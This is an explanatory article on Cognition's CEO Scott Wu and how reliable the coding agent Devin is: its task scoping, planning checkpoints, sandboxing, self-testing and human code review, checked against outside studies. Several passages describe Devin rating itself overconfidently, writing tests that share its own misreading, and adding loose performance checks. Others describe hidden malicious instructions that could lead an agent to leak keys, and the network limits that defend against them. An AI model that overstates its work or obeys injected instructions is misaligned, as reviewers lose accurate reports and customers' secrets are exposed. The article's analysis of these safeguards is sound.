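# Scott Wu on reliability, human review and trust in autonomous coding agents

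## Who is Scott Wu, and what does he count as a reliable coding agent?

Scott Wu is the co-founder and chief executive of Cognition, the American company that makes Devin. Devin is a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a software task over many steps, running commands and editing files itself. A user describes the task in writing, and Devin does it on its own computer in the cloud, then returns a proposed change to the code. Since 2024, Wu has been explaining when people can rely on such a change.

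Wu came to the subject from competitive programming, where contestants write code to solve problems within a time limit. AI Engineer's *Scott Wu*, a conference biography, lists three consecutive gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, from 2012 to 2014, the last with a perfect score. In 2017 he co-founded Lunchclub, a service that used AI to match people for professional meetings. He left in 2022 and started Cognition with Steven Hao and Walden Yan in late 2023. They launched Devin in March 2024.

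Some very large companies now depend on Devin's reliability. Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, said on an earnings call on October 13, 2026 that 14,000 of the bank's engineers use Devin (Shao, 2026, *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*). She said the bank had brought work in-house and cut its spending on technology vendors by 30% in a year as a result. On December 3, Cognition announced that it had raised over $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion (Cognition, 2026, *Cognition at $78B*). It reported run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $1.4 billion, up from $492 million in May (Cognition, 2026, *More Devins in More Places*).

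The December announcement also reports a 95% rise since September in the number of Devin's code changes that customers accept each day. Without a count of rejections, this figure measures how much people use Devin but gives little indication of how often Devin gets things right. Results with AI coding vary a lot. Dina (2026), in *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies*, cites a McKinsey survey of 334 product and engineering leaders, which found that AI more than doubled productivity in the top quarter of organisations, while productivity fell at 30% of all organisations. The survey covers AI in general, and McKinsey now has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells Devin jointly with Cognition.

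### One bug, from ticket to merged code

Suppose the "Clear" button on a shop's website empties the search box but leaves the old results on the screen. A colleague writes a ticket, a short description of the work, in a tracking program such as Jira, or mentions Devin in the team's Slack chat. The bug is somewhere in the repository, which holds the project's code and the history of its changes.

Wu described what happens next in a June 2024 talk, which AI Engineer's *The Making of Devin* summarises. A production system can run to thousands of files and hundreds of thousands of lines, and neither a person nor an AI could read all of it and immediately write the right correction, so the agent has to investigate. For work on Cognition's own code, Devin starts in a sandbox already configured to run the application. A sandbox is a separate computer that limits what an agent can reach and damage.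 Devin first reproduces the bug by opening the page, pressing the button and getting the stale results. It then adds print statements (lines that display what the program is doing as it runs), reads the logs, moves between the files they point to, edits a line or two and runs the page again. If the old results are still there, the first guess was wrong, and ruling it out narrows the search.

Once the button works, Devin opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that others can inspect before it joins the shared code. Continuous integration, a set of automatic checks and tests, runs on the proposal. A person or a program then inspects the change in a code review. In *Building an autonomous AI engineer*, an interview with Anthropic, whose Claude models Devin partly runs on, Wu said that Devin also sends a screen recording of itself clicking through the repaired feature. A reviewer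 who approves the change merges the pull request, adding it to the shared code.

Wu told Anthropic that success means completing this sequence without problems: "A well-scoped ticket comes in, the agent ships it, the PR gets merged." He said customers hold Cognition to that standard.

Wu's standard covers "well-scoped" tasks, so it assumes that a person has already decided how large and how clearly defined the task should be. It also depends on someone's decision to merge. That sensibly limits the count to work a team was willing to accept, but a merge is weak evidence of reliability if the inspection before it was poor. In an example from Wu's own talk, a Cognition engineer named Bryce asked Devin to add a search bar to the list of Devin sessions and told it not to bother testing. Devin reported trouble with the login process, and the team merged the change anyway. By Wu's standard that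 was a success, though, as AI Engineer points out, the example does not establish that the search bar had passed any end-to-end check.

### Why an agent faces a higher bar than code completion

Early coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored them. In Stripe's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on the evolution of AI coding agents*, Wu described such tools as making the person at the keyboard a little faster. Devin works asynchronously, so someone can delegate a whole ticket to it and do something else in the meantime. A programmer can dismiss a bad completion at a glance, but a bad decision ten minutes into an agent's run may go unnoticed for hours while the agent builds on it.

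Users "systematically under-specify tasks", Wu told Anthropic, because they have context that the agent lacks. Two years earlier, he had demonstrated this on stage by asking Devin to build a game for learning conference speakers' names, in which the player sees two photographs and one name and picks the matching face. The first version printed each speaker's name under the photograph. Wu conceded that he might not have specified the requirement precisely enough. A person would have guessed that the names should be hidden, and an agent also has to infer such unstated requirements or ask about them.

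If it does neither, Wu says, "a wrong starting point means the entire trajectory goes off course". The trajectory is the full series of steps in a run. Even a run that starts well can drift from its goal as it gets longer. Cognition therefore puts much of its engineering into noticing such drift and correcting it during the run, which Wu calls trajectory monitoring. He says 50 to 70 engineers work on fitting models into the product, which includes this monitoring and the prompts, tools and guardrails around each model.

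A long run can easily contain a mistake even when each step is reliable. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a run of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of being entirely right. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. An agent that executes its code can do better than this by noticing and undoing mistakes. But real errors are not independent, which can make the results worse. An agent that misreads the ticket can write a test from the same misreading, and the test will pass.

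Before the current generation of models, Wu says, the main problem was inconsistency. Some runs worked, but quality fell as the model had to keep track of more material, and results varied too much for anyone to trust the agent alone. An outside trial from that period fits his description. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) report that their team at the AI company Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks, of which 14 failed, 3 succeeded and 3 were inconclusive. They found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. In one case, Devin spent more than a day trying to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which does not support that.

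The unpredictability arguably did more harm than the low score, since a tool that succeeds on 15% of tasks is still useful to someone who knows which 15%. Even so, "consistency" understates the problem. Devin failed 14 of 20 tasks, so its average was poor as well as its results being uneven. The trial was small and tested a version of Devin that is long out of date, so it supports Wu's account of the past but is not evidence of how the product performs in late 2026.

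Wu credits the improvement since then mainly to better models. He says that after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.6 in 2024, Cognition's own engineers merged 3.5 times as many pull requests per week. He explains that there were suddenly many more tasks worth handing over. The figure therefore reflects both a more capable agent and a team that used it more, and it comes from an interview that the model's maker published.

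### From high school student to junior engineer

Wu tends to describe Devin's ability by comparing it to a person at a certain career stage. In the June 2024 talk he called agents "enthusiastic interns" that try hard, lack knowledge, make mistakes and ask questions. By May 2025, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside Devin*, Devin had gone from a "high school CS student" to a "junior engineer" in about a year. A written summary of a Wu interview, *Scott Wu on Devin and the Future of Software Engineering*, puts "college intern" between the two. "We like to call Devin a junior engineer today," Wu told Stripe soon after Cognition bought the code-editor company Windsurf in July 2025. He had in mind simple features and fixes, along with tedious jobs such as version upgrades and migrations, which move code from one system or language to another.

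These titles are impressions rather than test results. Wu's qualification that the ability is "jagged" is probably more useful to a manager than the titles. According to the same summary, this means Devin outpaced people at certain tasks, such as searching code, writing documentation and routine refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), but still needed a human to steer complex decisions about a system's architecture. People's skills are uneven too, but a manager who has watched a junior engineer handle one hard problem can usually guess how they will do on the next, and that guess is much less reliable with Devin.

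The titles are also out of date. Cognition now describes its agents as "a team of coworkers", and in November 2026 it launched Devin Bots, which manage teams of Devins for days or weeks. The "high school CS student" of early 2024 was the product Cognition had introduced as "the first AI software engineer".

### The March 2024 launch

Wu's launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024), gave as its main result Devin's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects in which automatic tests check whether a fix works. Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of the collection. The best earlier system had resolved 1.96%, or 4.80% when researchers told it exactly which files to edit. This was a big jump for its time, though Devin still failed on about six problems in seven. Cognition published its *SWE-bench technical report*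 (2024) three days after the post.

The argument was over the claim in Wu's post that Devin had done "real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelance work. A video showed one of them. Futurism's *Blame Devin* quotes Cognition's promise that Devin could "make money taking on messy tasks" there. Within days, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* asked whether the launch was a marketing stunt. In April, Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the Upwork video in detail.

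80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* describes what Brown and other critics found. The client had asked for detailed instructions for running an existing computer-vision model on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which left out the part about instructions, and told it to figure out the rest. Devin then impressively tracked down an error, but in a file it had created itself. Devin took many hours, while Brown answered the client's actual question in about half an hour. The machine learning engineer Devansh added that the job looked hand-picked, because the words "road damage" were visible in the search box.

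Devin also had defenders who had used it. Shawn Wang, a developer and writer known as swyx, called it slow, expensive and clumsy with Git, the standard program for tracking code changes, but still the best coding agent he had seen. He joined Cognition in 2025. According to Turing Post's history of Cognition, developers split at once into believers and sceptics, and the company's team "jumped in to clarify".

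Companies pick flattering examples for promotional videos, and viewers should expect that. Replacing the client's request with an easier one is much worse, including by Wu's own standards. If the main difficulty for an agent is working out what the user wants from an incomplete request, the video left that difficulty out. It showed Devin setting up software, hitting errors and working through them, which was new to most viewers in early 2024, but it didn't show Devin doing the job the client had posted.

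### What Wu means by trust

When Wu talks about trusting an agent, he mostly means that its work is dependable, but he also means that its access is secure. He told Shao that Devin Bots run on separate cloud computers, away from the passwords and keys on engineers' laptops, and that administrators choose which repositories and tools each bot can reach. One threat he has in mind is an agent following malicious instructions hidden in something it reads.

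People who study AI risk often also use the word when asking whether a capable system might secretly pursue aims that its users and makers never intended. Wu doesn't discuss this in his interviews with Anthropic and Stripe or in his 2024 talk, though he may still have a view on it. His broader remarks about AI concern capability and jobs. In Every's *How Cognition Built the World's First Coding Agent Before Claude Code*, he argues, while admitting to being "a little bit facetious", that artificial general intelligence has already arrived by the tests people would have set a decade ago. Jinju Hong of DigitalToday reports that Wu said in May 2026 that Cognition never thought of Devin as replacing humans. The AI Agent Index's entry on *Devin*, from the product's early period, lists Cognition's safety policies as "Unknown".

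## Which tasks should an agent get, and when should a person step in?

In a May 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, Wu gave his rule for choosing and scoping a ticket, which is that "you want to be giving Devin tasks, not problems". His examples of tasks were quick front-end features, bug fixes, tests and documentation. "The checkout page is slow" is a problem, because nobody has found out why or decided what to change. "Load the product photos only when the customer scrolls to them" is a task, because the change is clear and anyone can check whether it worked.

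Wu said that new users see a blank page and try all sorts of things. He would rather they gave Devin the easier tickets from those they already wanted done that week. Along the way they would learn what Devin needs in order to test its own code, and then they could scale up.

People still have to turn a problem into a task by investigating it and choosing between possible fixes, which is often the hard part. Coding takes up only 20% of engineering time, according to *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, Cognition's assessment of its own product. Planning and reviewing take up much of the rest.

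### How the tasks grew

At a conference in June 2025, Wu described the kinds of work Devin had taken on since Cognition began. AI Engineer's *Devin 2.0 and the Future of SWE* (2025) gives an edited account of the talk. Wu said that each harder kind of work forced Cognition to build something new around the model.

Customers first used Devin widely for repetitive migrations. A company that moves from JavaScript to TypeScript, a related language with stricter checks, has to make much the same change in file after file. The upgrade guide may spell out the steps, but each file still takes some judgment, so find-and-replace often isn't enough. Cognition added Playbooks, written procedures that Devin follows step by step. It then added a memory called Knowledge, so that a correction someone makes on one file carries over to the next. It has since rebuilt that memory several times.

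Wu imagined a migration of ten thousand files to explain why consistency matters. To use invented percentages, if Devin converts 98% of the files correctly, 200 are wrong, and at 99.9%, 10 are wrong. How much work these errors create depends on how easily people can find them. If all 200 bad files fail an automatic check, an engineer has a list to work through. If they pass but behave slightly differently from before, somebody has to inspect all ten thousand, which takes 333 hours at two minutes a file. Migrations suit an agent partly because programs can check much of the result. Many of the 200 errors would probably share a cause, so one remembered correction could prevent dozens of them.

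In late summer and early autumn of 2024, Devin was taking on small bugs and features, usually in one or two files. Wu's example was a dropdown list of repositories that should show the selected ones at the top. The edit was small, but Devin couldn't tell whether it worked without running the project. So Cognition let customers set up a repository once, with everything installed, and save a snapshot that Devin could load at the start of a job or return to if something broke.

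Later that autumn, Devin took on bugs where the report describes a symptom and nobody knows the cause. The fix might run to hundreds of lines across several files, and an edit that looks right in one file can be wrong if the matching edit elsewhere is missing. Devin needed to know how parts of the code were connected, so Cognition gave it tools that trace function calls, along with the history of past changes, which shows which files tend to change together. Wu compared the difficulty to an engineer's first day, when a person may know the programming language well but not the codebase.

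In spring 2025 the people assigning the work became part of the difficulty, because they often didn't know exactly what they wanted. Someone who asks for better error handling has to list the possible errors and decide what should happen in each case. Cognition let people explore the code with Devin before giving it a task. DeepWiki, a set of automatically written pages about a codebase, explains how the parts fit together, and a search tool answers questions about particular parts. Once the person knows what to change, the conversation becomes the instructions for the task.

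The last stage, in June 2025, was handing Devin many backlog tickets at once. Devin now had to work out which of a company's repositories each ticket belonged to and whether the ticket had enough information for it to start.

Wu sells the product he was describing, and AI Engineer's account gives no success rate for any stage. His history shows when Cognition thought Devin was ready for each kind of task, and customers might have dated the stages later.

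### The points where a person steps in

Wu wants people to focus on a few checkpoints. The person and Devin settle the plan together. Devin then works alone, asking about any decision it can't make with confidence, and returns with a pull request for review. According to an unsigned summary of the podcast interview, *Scott Wu on Devin and the Future of Software Engineering*, Cognition's engineers also check in on architectural decisions and on how the front end looks and behaves.

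In his June talk, Wu illustrated this with the example of a person closely watching 10–20% of a task while Devin does the other 80–90% alone. AI Engineer points out that these proportions are an example, not a measurement. Wu also said most of his engineers worked with up to five Devins at once. If the proportions refer to time, five simultaneous tasks would take between half and all of an engineer's attention.

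The plan is probably the most valuable checkpoint, because Devin handles later changes badly. Cognition concedes in its performance review that Devin handles clear instructions at the start well but "usually performs worse when you keep telling it more" mid-task. An engineer therefore has to get more of the scoping right in advance than with a human junior, whom a manager can coach as the task changes. The review doesn't distinguish new requirements from answers to Devin's questions, which may well do less harm.

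Much depends on the plan, but by default Devin doesn't need a person to approve it. Cognition's product guide *Interactive Planning* explains that Devin searches the code, lists the relevant files and its questions, and usually then proposes a detailed plan. It waits 30 seconds for feedback and proceeds if nobody replies. A user can click "Wait for my approval", which Cognition recommends for complex tasks, or change the default.

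Thirty seconds is enough for someone watching the screen, but anyone who has handed over the ticket and moved on to other work will miss the plan. For a small ticket this hardly matters, because the worst likely result is a discarded pull request. For a larger one, a team that wants a person to approve the plan has to turn on that requirement.

People can also step in in other ways. When Devin takes a ticket from Linear, a program for tracking work, the ticket shows its to-do list and a running log of its actions. Users can send it further instructions or stop it, according to Cognition's documentation. Devin Desktop, the version for a programmer's own computer, has a mode that produces a detailed plan before any code.

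In January 2026 Google added a second AI agent to Jules, its coding agent, to criticise and improve any plan that no person was going to review. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. That is a modest gain, and the announcement doesn't give the starting failure rate. Because the reviewer was software, the result supports checking plans in general more than it supports having a person check them.

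### When should Devin ask for help?

A person who isn't watching an agent depends on it to recognize when it needs help. But if the agent asks about everything, the person has to keep answering and can't leave it to work in the background. Wu told Anthropic that an agent has to "ask the right questions back". In the same interview, he praised models that can infer the other details the user has in mind from a two-line description. These two aims are in tension, because an agent that fills in a detail itself doesn't ask the user about it.

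Cognition's most visible attempt to handle this is a green, yellow or red rating of Devin's chance of completing a task. It began showing these ratings on Linear tickets in April 2025 and extended them to whole sessions with Devin 2.1 on May 15. The company acknowledged in its 2025 release notes that "coding agents can be overconfident". Devin 2.1 gave a rating at the start of a session, after making a plan, and whenever it answered a question about the code. If the rating was green, it went ahead. If the rating was yellow or red, it waited for the user to approve the plan, and the user could answer its questions to help it reach green.

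Devin still gives these ratings when a team plans its backlog. The team can select a batch of tickets for Devin to comment on before it writes any code. According to Cognition's current instructions, green means Devin can handle the ticket alone, yellow means it has specific questions, and red means the ticket is best given to a human engineer. A team can also set a green label to start the coding session automatically. The guide to interactive planning doesn't mention the colours, so it is unclear whether a yellow or red rating still halts an ordinary session as it did in May 2025.

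Nobody appears to have published evidence that the ratings are accurate. Cognition says in its release note that, in its data, they are "highly correlated with success", but it gives no figures. A correlation alone doesn't tell a team how far to rely on a green rating. Suppose that 70% of green tickets and 30% of red ones end in a merge (these numbers are invented too). The ratings would be closely related to success, but if a team let every green ticket start automatically, three in ten would still not be merged. To set a sensible rule, a customer needs to know what share of each colour succeeds, preferably on its own code. If it gives all its red tickets to people, it won't find out how many Devin could have done.

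Self-rating can also fail the way self-written tests do, because an agent that misreads a ticket may still rate itself green. The rating is most useful when Devin can tell that information is missing, such as which of two repositories a ticket refers to.

Trajectory monitoring is meant to deal with runs that go wrong after they start. Wu told Anthropic that Cognition has to retune it, along with the prompts and guardrails, whenever the company changes which model does which part of the work. He didn't say what signs the monitoring checks for or how often it catches a failing run.

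In its January 2025 release notes, Cognition advised customers to keep sessions under 10 ACUs, the units it bills in, because "Devin's performance degrades in long sessions". Later that month it began showing users Devin's reasons for each action, so that they could see why a run was stuck. In February it reported that Devin was less likely to get stuck in a loop while trying to fix failed checks. So customers were doing some of the monitoring themselves, by keeping jobs short and checking on any that ran long.

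### Does the advice work?

Wu's advice to start with easier tickets assumes that people can tell which tickets will be easy for an agent. The Answer.AI team couldn't tell in its trial of Devin, which ended with 3 successes in 20 tasks. The tasks ranged from building new projects to research and changes to existing code. Devin was competent at connecting services through their APIs, and ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations* mentions an early success in which it pulled a Notion database into Google Sheets. It then struggled with jobs that seemed simpler. The team wrote in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* that the time they spent trying to rescue failing tasks bothered them more than the failures themselves. Giving up early on a failing run is probably still a good habit with today's Devin.

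An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI also had a poor start with Devin, but the result fits Wu's advice better. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) describes giving Devin ten varied tasks on the company's chat application, at a cost of $212. Devin fully succeeded only at the simplest task and partly succeeded at one other. The test took place in December 2024, just after the stage at which Wu says Devin was taking on broader bugs.

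Liquid AI kept its subscription anyway. Four months later, tuliren had learned to expect Devin to complete 30–50% of the work. Devin could still get stuck and struggle to recover, for example when testing a complicated function that needed many stand-ins for other parts of the program. Splitting the function into smaller ones and testing them one at a time solved the problem. This followed Wu's advice, but it took an engineer who understood the code well enough to see where to split the function.

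*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger sample of 7,156 pull requests that five coding agents made to public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. An AI model had sorted the requests by type of task, and the researchers calculated how many of each type the projects merged.

| Type of task | Share merged, all five agents |
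|---|---|
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| Refactoring | 71.2% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

The order broadly supports Wu. Routine work with a clear result does best, and the worst results come from making code faster, which Wu gave as an example of work that needs investigation first. Part of the gap may come from reviewers, though, who may check a documentation change less strictly than a change to how the program runs.

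The figures for Devin alone fit his advice less well. Wu lists bug fixes among the good tasks for Devin, and small ones were the second stage in his history, but projects merged only 45.6% of Devin's bug fixes, against 83.0% for OpenAI's Codex and 80.4% for Cursor. "Bug fix" is evidently too broad a category to be a useful guide. It includes fixing a wrong label on a button and fixing a crash that happens once a week, and only the first is obviously a task in Wu's sense.

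Devin was the only one of the five whose acceptance rate rose consistently, from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks. The trend line rises 0.77 percentage points a week, but Devin's results swung a lot between weeks, and the trend accounts for only about a third of that variation. From May 19 to July 30, 2025, close to the end of the period, projects merged 68.0% of its requests, so the 80% is better read as the top of a smoothed curve than as a level Devin had settled at.

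Pinna and colleagues suggest that the rise may understate Devin's progress, because over the same months it worked on more new features, which they count as harder work. This is less convincing for Devin than it would be for another agent, because Devin did so poorly on bug fixes that if features took their place, the shift would have raised its average. The researchers say they can't identify the cause of the trend, which could be better models, more experienced users or different tasks. They also left out pull requests that nobody but the creator had reviewed or commented on, and they had no access to private company code, where Devin does much of its paid work.

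Cognition's performance review covers that private work, though with far less detail about method. Cognition reports that Devin's merge rate rose from 34% to 67% in a year. It says Devin does best on jobs with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. One large bank had hundreds of thousands of data-processing files to migrate, and Devin took three to four hours on each, compared with 30 to 40 for a human engineer. But Devin can't take an ambiguous project from start to finish using its own judgment, and for visual design it needs details as specific as colour codes and spacing values.

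Cognition's 67% is close to what Pinna and colleagues found for mid-2025, which makes it more believable. But Cognition's figure for the previous year is 34%, while the researchers' curve begins at about 60% in late December 2024. The company doesn't say how many pull requests it counted or which customers they came from, so the two series may cover different kinds of work. Cognition attributes the doubling partly to Devin's better understanding of large codebases. Its customers also had a year to learn which tickets to hand over, which would have raised the merge rate even if Devin had stayed the same.

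## How do isolation, testing and human review keep bad code out?

Devin can produce a bad pull request even from a well-chosen ticket. Cognition has Devin work on an isolated machine and test its own code, and Wu wants a person to read the changes before a team merges them. Isolation protects a company's systems while Devin is working, but it doesn't improve the code, so testing and review have to catch mistakes such as a wrong price calculation.

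### What a separate machine protects

Devin has had its own machine from the beginning. Wu's launch post described a "sandboxed compute environment" with a command line, a code editor and a browser. In Every's *Cognition’s CEO on What Comes After Code*, an interview from soon after the Windsurf purchase, he compared Devin to an engineer at the next desk with their own computer. He said using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was more like letting a helper take over your computer. If Devin deletes the wrong folder, it deletes its own copy and leaves the user's files intact.

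Customers can also restore Devin's machine to a saved snapshot if something breaks. A snapshot can't recall an email or bring back records that Devin deleted from a live database, so the machine's access to outside systems matters more than how easily customers can reset it.

Wu described such limits to Shao when Cognition launched Devin Bots in November 2026. Cognition uses separate computers, restrictions on repositories and tools, and network controls. The network controls are intended to stop unauthorised data transfers even if the model follows a hidden instruction.

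Devin still needs some keys to do its job. Cognition says in its technical documentation that it decrypts a customer's stored secrets at the start of a session and loads them as environment variables, settings that programs can read. The interface hides them from people. Running Devin on a separate computer protects the keys a team never gave it, but the team has to decide which ones to hand over.

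An administrator can limit what happens if Devin misuses those keys. Cognition's *Security profiles*, a product guide, describes reusable sets of restrictions for Devin's sessions. A profile can list the only internet addresses the machine may contact. If Devin follows instructions on a malicious web page to send a key to an unlisted site, the connection fails. Devin can request access to a blocked address, and a person can approve the request. A profile can also give Devin read-only access to repositories, or restrict the connectors through which it uses other programs.

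These restrictions are all optional, so they only help customers who turn them on. Teams can override a profile that an administrator has recommended, but they can't loosen a mandatory one, and starting another session doesn't remove its limits. A Bot can have a profile that covers the sessions it starts. When restrictions change, a running session keeps the old ones until it next restarts or wakes from sleep. Customers who run Devin on their own infrastructure must enforce the network limits themselves.

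Wu's description of isolation also fits only the cloud version of Devin. As Real Python explains, the command-line version works directly with the files and credentials on the user's computer.

### What Devin's own tests can miss

Wu told Every that an AI system gets unusually clear feedback on code because it can run the code. Devin catches many ordinary mistakes, such as a missing file or a page that crashes when it loads, by repeatedly running and correcting its code. These tests are useful only if Devin's copy of the project matches the real one, which is partly why the sandbox is hard to build. Wu told Anthropic that Cognition had rebuilt the sandbox many times, and that each machine has to start quickly with the latest code and the right supporting software.

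Devin can now start Windows, Mac and Linux machines for testing, according to Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer*. It also keeps working after it opens a pull request and, by default, follows up on the results of continuous integration. On November 13, administrators gained a switch to turn off this follow-up, according to Cognition's *Devin release notes for 2026* (2026).

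The screen recordings are probably the most useful part for a busy reviewer. A minute of video would have shown whether Bryce's search bar worked. But a recording covers only the path that Devin clicked through, so it won't show what happens when two customers press the button at the same time, or whether a stranger can open the page without logging in.

Tests that Devin writes itself have a deeper weakness, because they can repeat a mistake in the code. Suppose a shop lets customers return goods for 30 days after delivery, and a ticket asks for a refund button that disappears after the deadline. Devin assumes that the period starts with the order, so it writes code and a test in which the button disappears 31 days after the order. The test passes, and the recording looks right too, because the button disappears when Devin expects. But a customer whose parcel took two weeks to arrive has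 lost almost half the return period.

More tests from the same author wouldn't help, since they would all count from the wrong day. An older test written by someone who knew the rule, or a reviewer from the returns department, might catch the mistake. In its 2025 performance review of Devin, Cognition recommends this kind of separation, in which people write the instructions for a batch of tests, Devin writes the tests, and the people responsible for the code check whether the tests cover all its logic.

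Cognition reports in the same review that test coverage, the share of the code that runs during tests, typically rises from 50–60% to 80–90% when companies use Devin. The refund code would count as fully covered, so the increase is a reason to expect fewer crashes but only weak evidence that the code behaves correctly.

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 changes in which six coding agents, including Devin, tried to make public software projects run faster. They re-ran 30 that the projects had merged, choosing only changes in which the agent had also added or edited a test. Fourteen of the 30 altered the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. This share is worrying because a speed improvement shouldn't change the results, but the sample is small and some of the differences may never matter to a user.

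One of Devin's changes in the study included a test that checked its claim only loosely. Devin sped up a function in Cal.com, a scheduling program, and reported that its running time had fallen from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds. The test it added would pass if the function finished within two seconds. Three minutes later, a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) suggested tightening the limit to one second. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. The test would still pass if most of the improvement disappeared, though a generous limit is sensible because test machines vary in speed.

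In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu argues that agents have made it easier than ever to reach a given level of quality with effective testing. Yet he thinks software quality is getting worse, which suggests that developers' usual habits with agents don't work very well. This is his impression of the industry, not a measurement, but it fits Qi and colleagues' finding that only 11% of the agents' speed improvements came with a performance test or benchmark.

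### How long should a person spend reading?

Wu wants people to review the agent's pull requests (PRs). "You want to be able to read the diffs," he told Every, referring to the views that show which lines have changed. Around the same time, he told Stripe about the benefit of handing a migration to an agent: "You reviewed the PR in five minutes, and that's all done."

Five minutes may be enough to review a small, repetitive change that automatic checks cover well, but it is very little for several hundred lines that contain a mistake like the refund one. If an engineer runs five Devins and each finishes four pull requests a day, reviewing all 20 takes 100 minutes at five minutes each. At twenty minutes each, it takes six hours and forty minutes, most of a working day.

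Even with the longer review, delegating any single task still saves time. Cognition says Devin is best at jobs that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours, and twenty minutes is less than a tenth of that. But the time saved on writing lets a team produce more code than it has time to read. The engineer can then start fewer tasks, let finished work pile up, or read faster, which is the option others are least likely to notice.

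Figures in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* suggest that many teams are under this pressure. The company Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams and found that as teams went from low to high AI use, the median review time rose by 441.5% and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Osmani finds the second figure the hardest to dismiss, because nobody had decided to stop reviewing. The data, from March 2026, don't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in those teams.

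When Cognition introduced Devin Review, a tool for inspecting pull requests, it wrote, "As code generation gets easier, code review is the new bottleneck." It announced the tool on January 21, 2026, according to TestingCatalog (2026), and offered it free during the early release.

Devin Review groups related edits in a pull request, displays moved code cleanly, and flags possible bugs with explanations. Code-hosting sites usually list changed files alphabetically, so a reviewer has to work out which edits belong together, and a moved block of code can look like a large deletion in one place and a large addition in another. Cognition said in *Fast and Comprehensive Code Review, Now in Windsurf* (May 2026) that the tool was checking hundreds of thousands of pull requests a day.

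Better organisation could make twenty minutes of reading much more useful. The bug-finding is harder to rely on, particularly with Autofix, a feature that lets Devin repair the problems Devin Review finds. One company's software can then write, inspect and correct the code. A fresh inspection may well catch mistakes the first agent missed. But if Devin Review has no more information about the shop's return policy than Devin had, it has no basis for flagging the refund button.

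Cognition leaves decisions about architecture, product behaviour, trade-offs and edge cases to people. When the return period starts is clearly a question of product behaviour, but a person can decide it only if they notice it. A reviewer who reads only the flagged lines may miss the line that counts the return period from the wrong day.

Since November 2026, customers have been able to see how often people fixed, rejected or ignored Devin Review's findings. These figures are a good way to discover that the tool raises too many false alarms, but they don't include the number of bugs it missed. A team would need that number before it could safely stop reading the code.

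Cognition wrote in the 2025 performance review that Devin could make a first pass and catch obvious issues, but human review was still necessary "because code quality is not straightforwardly verifiable". A program can check that a function returns the right total, but it is much harder to check automatically that the function belongs in that part of the codebase or doesn't duplicate one that another team maintains. Duplicated code may work when the team merges it and cause trouble a year later, when someone corrects one copy and forgets the other.

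Models have improved a lot since that review, but Cognition still held a similar view in October 2026. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), its announcement of a coding benchmark, said that models' difficulty with unstated constraints and long-term consequences was "forcing human intervention".

### Does human review make a measurable difference?

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of agents' work on GitHub to compare pull requests that people commented on with those that received comments only from review software. Their main comparison covers 2,456 pull requests with comments but no formal decision from a reviewer, because the software never gave such decisions by itself.

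| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1,176 | 68.37% | 21.60% |
| Mostly people | 278 | 67.99% | 14.75% |
| People and software equally | 604 | 61.09% | 21.19% |
| Mostly software | 117 | 63.25% | 14.53% |
| Software only | 281 | 45.20% | 34.88% |

The rest were still open. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that reviewing software should assist people rather than replace them. That is sensible advice, but their comparison doesn't establish it, because reviewing software often comments on every pull request automatically, while people choose which ones to review. If a project has no use for a change, its maintainers may ignore it, leaving only the automatic comments. A human comment wouldn't have saved that change, because nobody wanted it. The researchers acknowledge that correlation doesn't imply causation.

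The researchers also checked whether the review comments could explain the failures. Of the 98 pull requests that only software reviewed and projects closed without merging, 60.2% had mostly noisy comments, with fewer than about a third raising a significant problem such as a crash or a security flaw. They sorted comments partly by keyword, so they may have missed useful ones. More importantly, they didn't sort the comments on merged pull requests, so we can't tell whether noisy comments contributed to the failures. The data also predates Devin Review.

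A merge rate is an odd way to judge a safeguard, because a reviewer who catches more bad code will reject more pull requests and lower the rate. If human reviewers merged 68% of a batch of pull requests and software reviewers merged 45%, the software might be useless or just stricter. Someone would have to check the code afterwards to find out which.

Qi and colleagues checked some of it in September 2026. They also compared agents with people in five of the projects, where Devin had written almost all of the agents' changes. The projects merged 41% of the agents' performance improvements and 80% of the human ones. Among changes that a reviewer had approved, the rates were 95% and 96%, so the gap arose before approval.

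This could mean that Devin's changes were worse, or that reviewers were warier of them. It could also mean that people try speculative ideas with Devin and drop the ones that don't work out, which they would be less likely to do with a colleague's work. Five projects and one kind of task are too few to tell which explanation is right.

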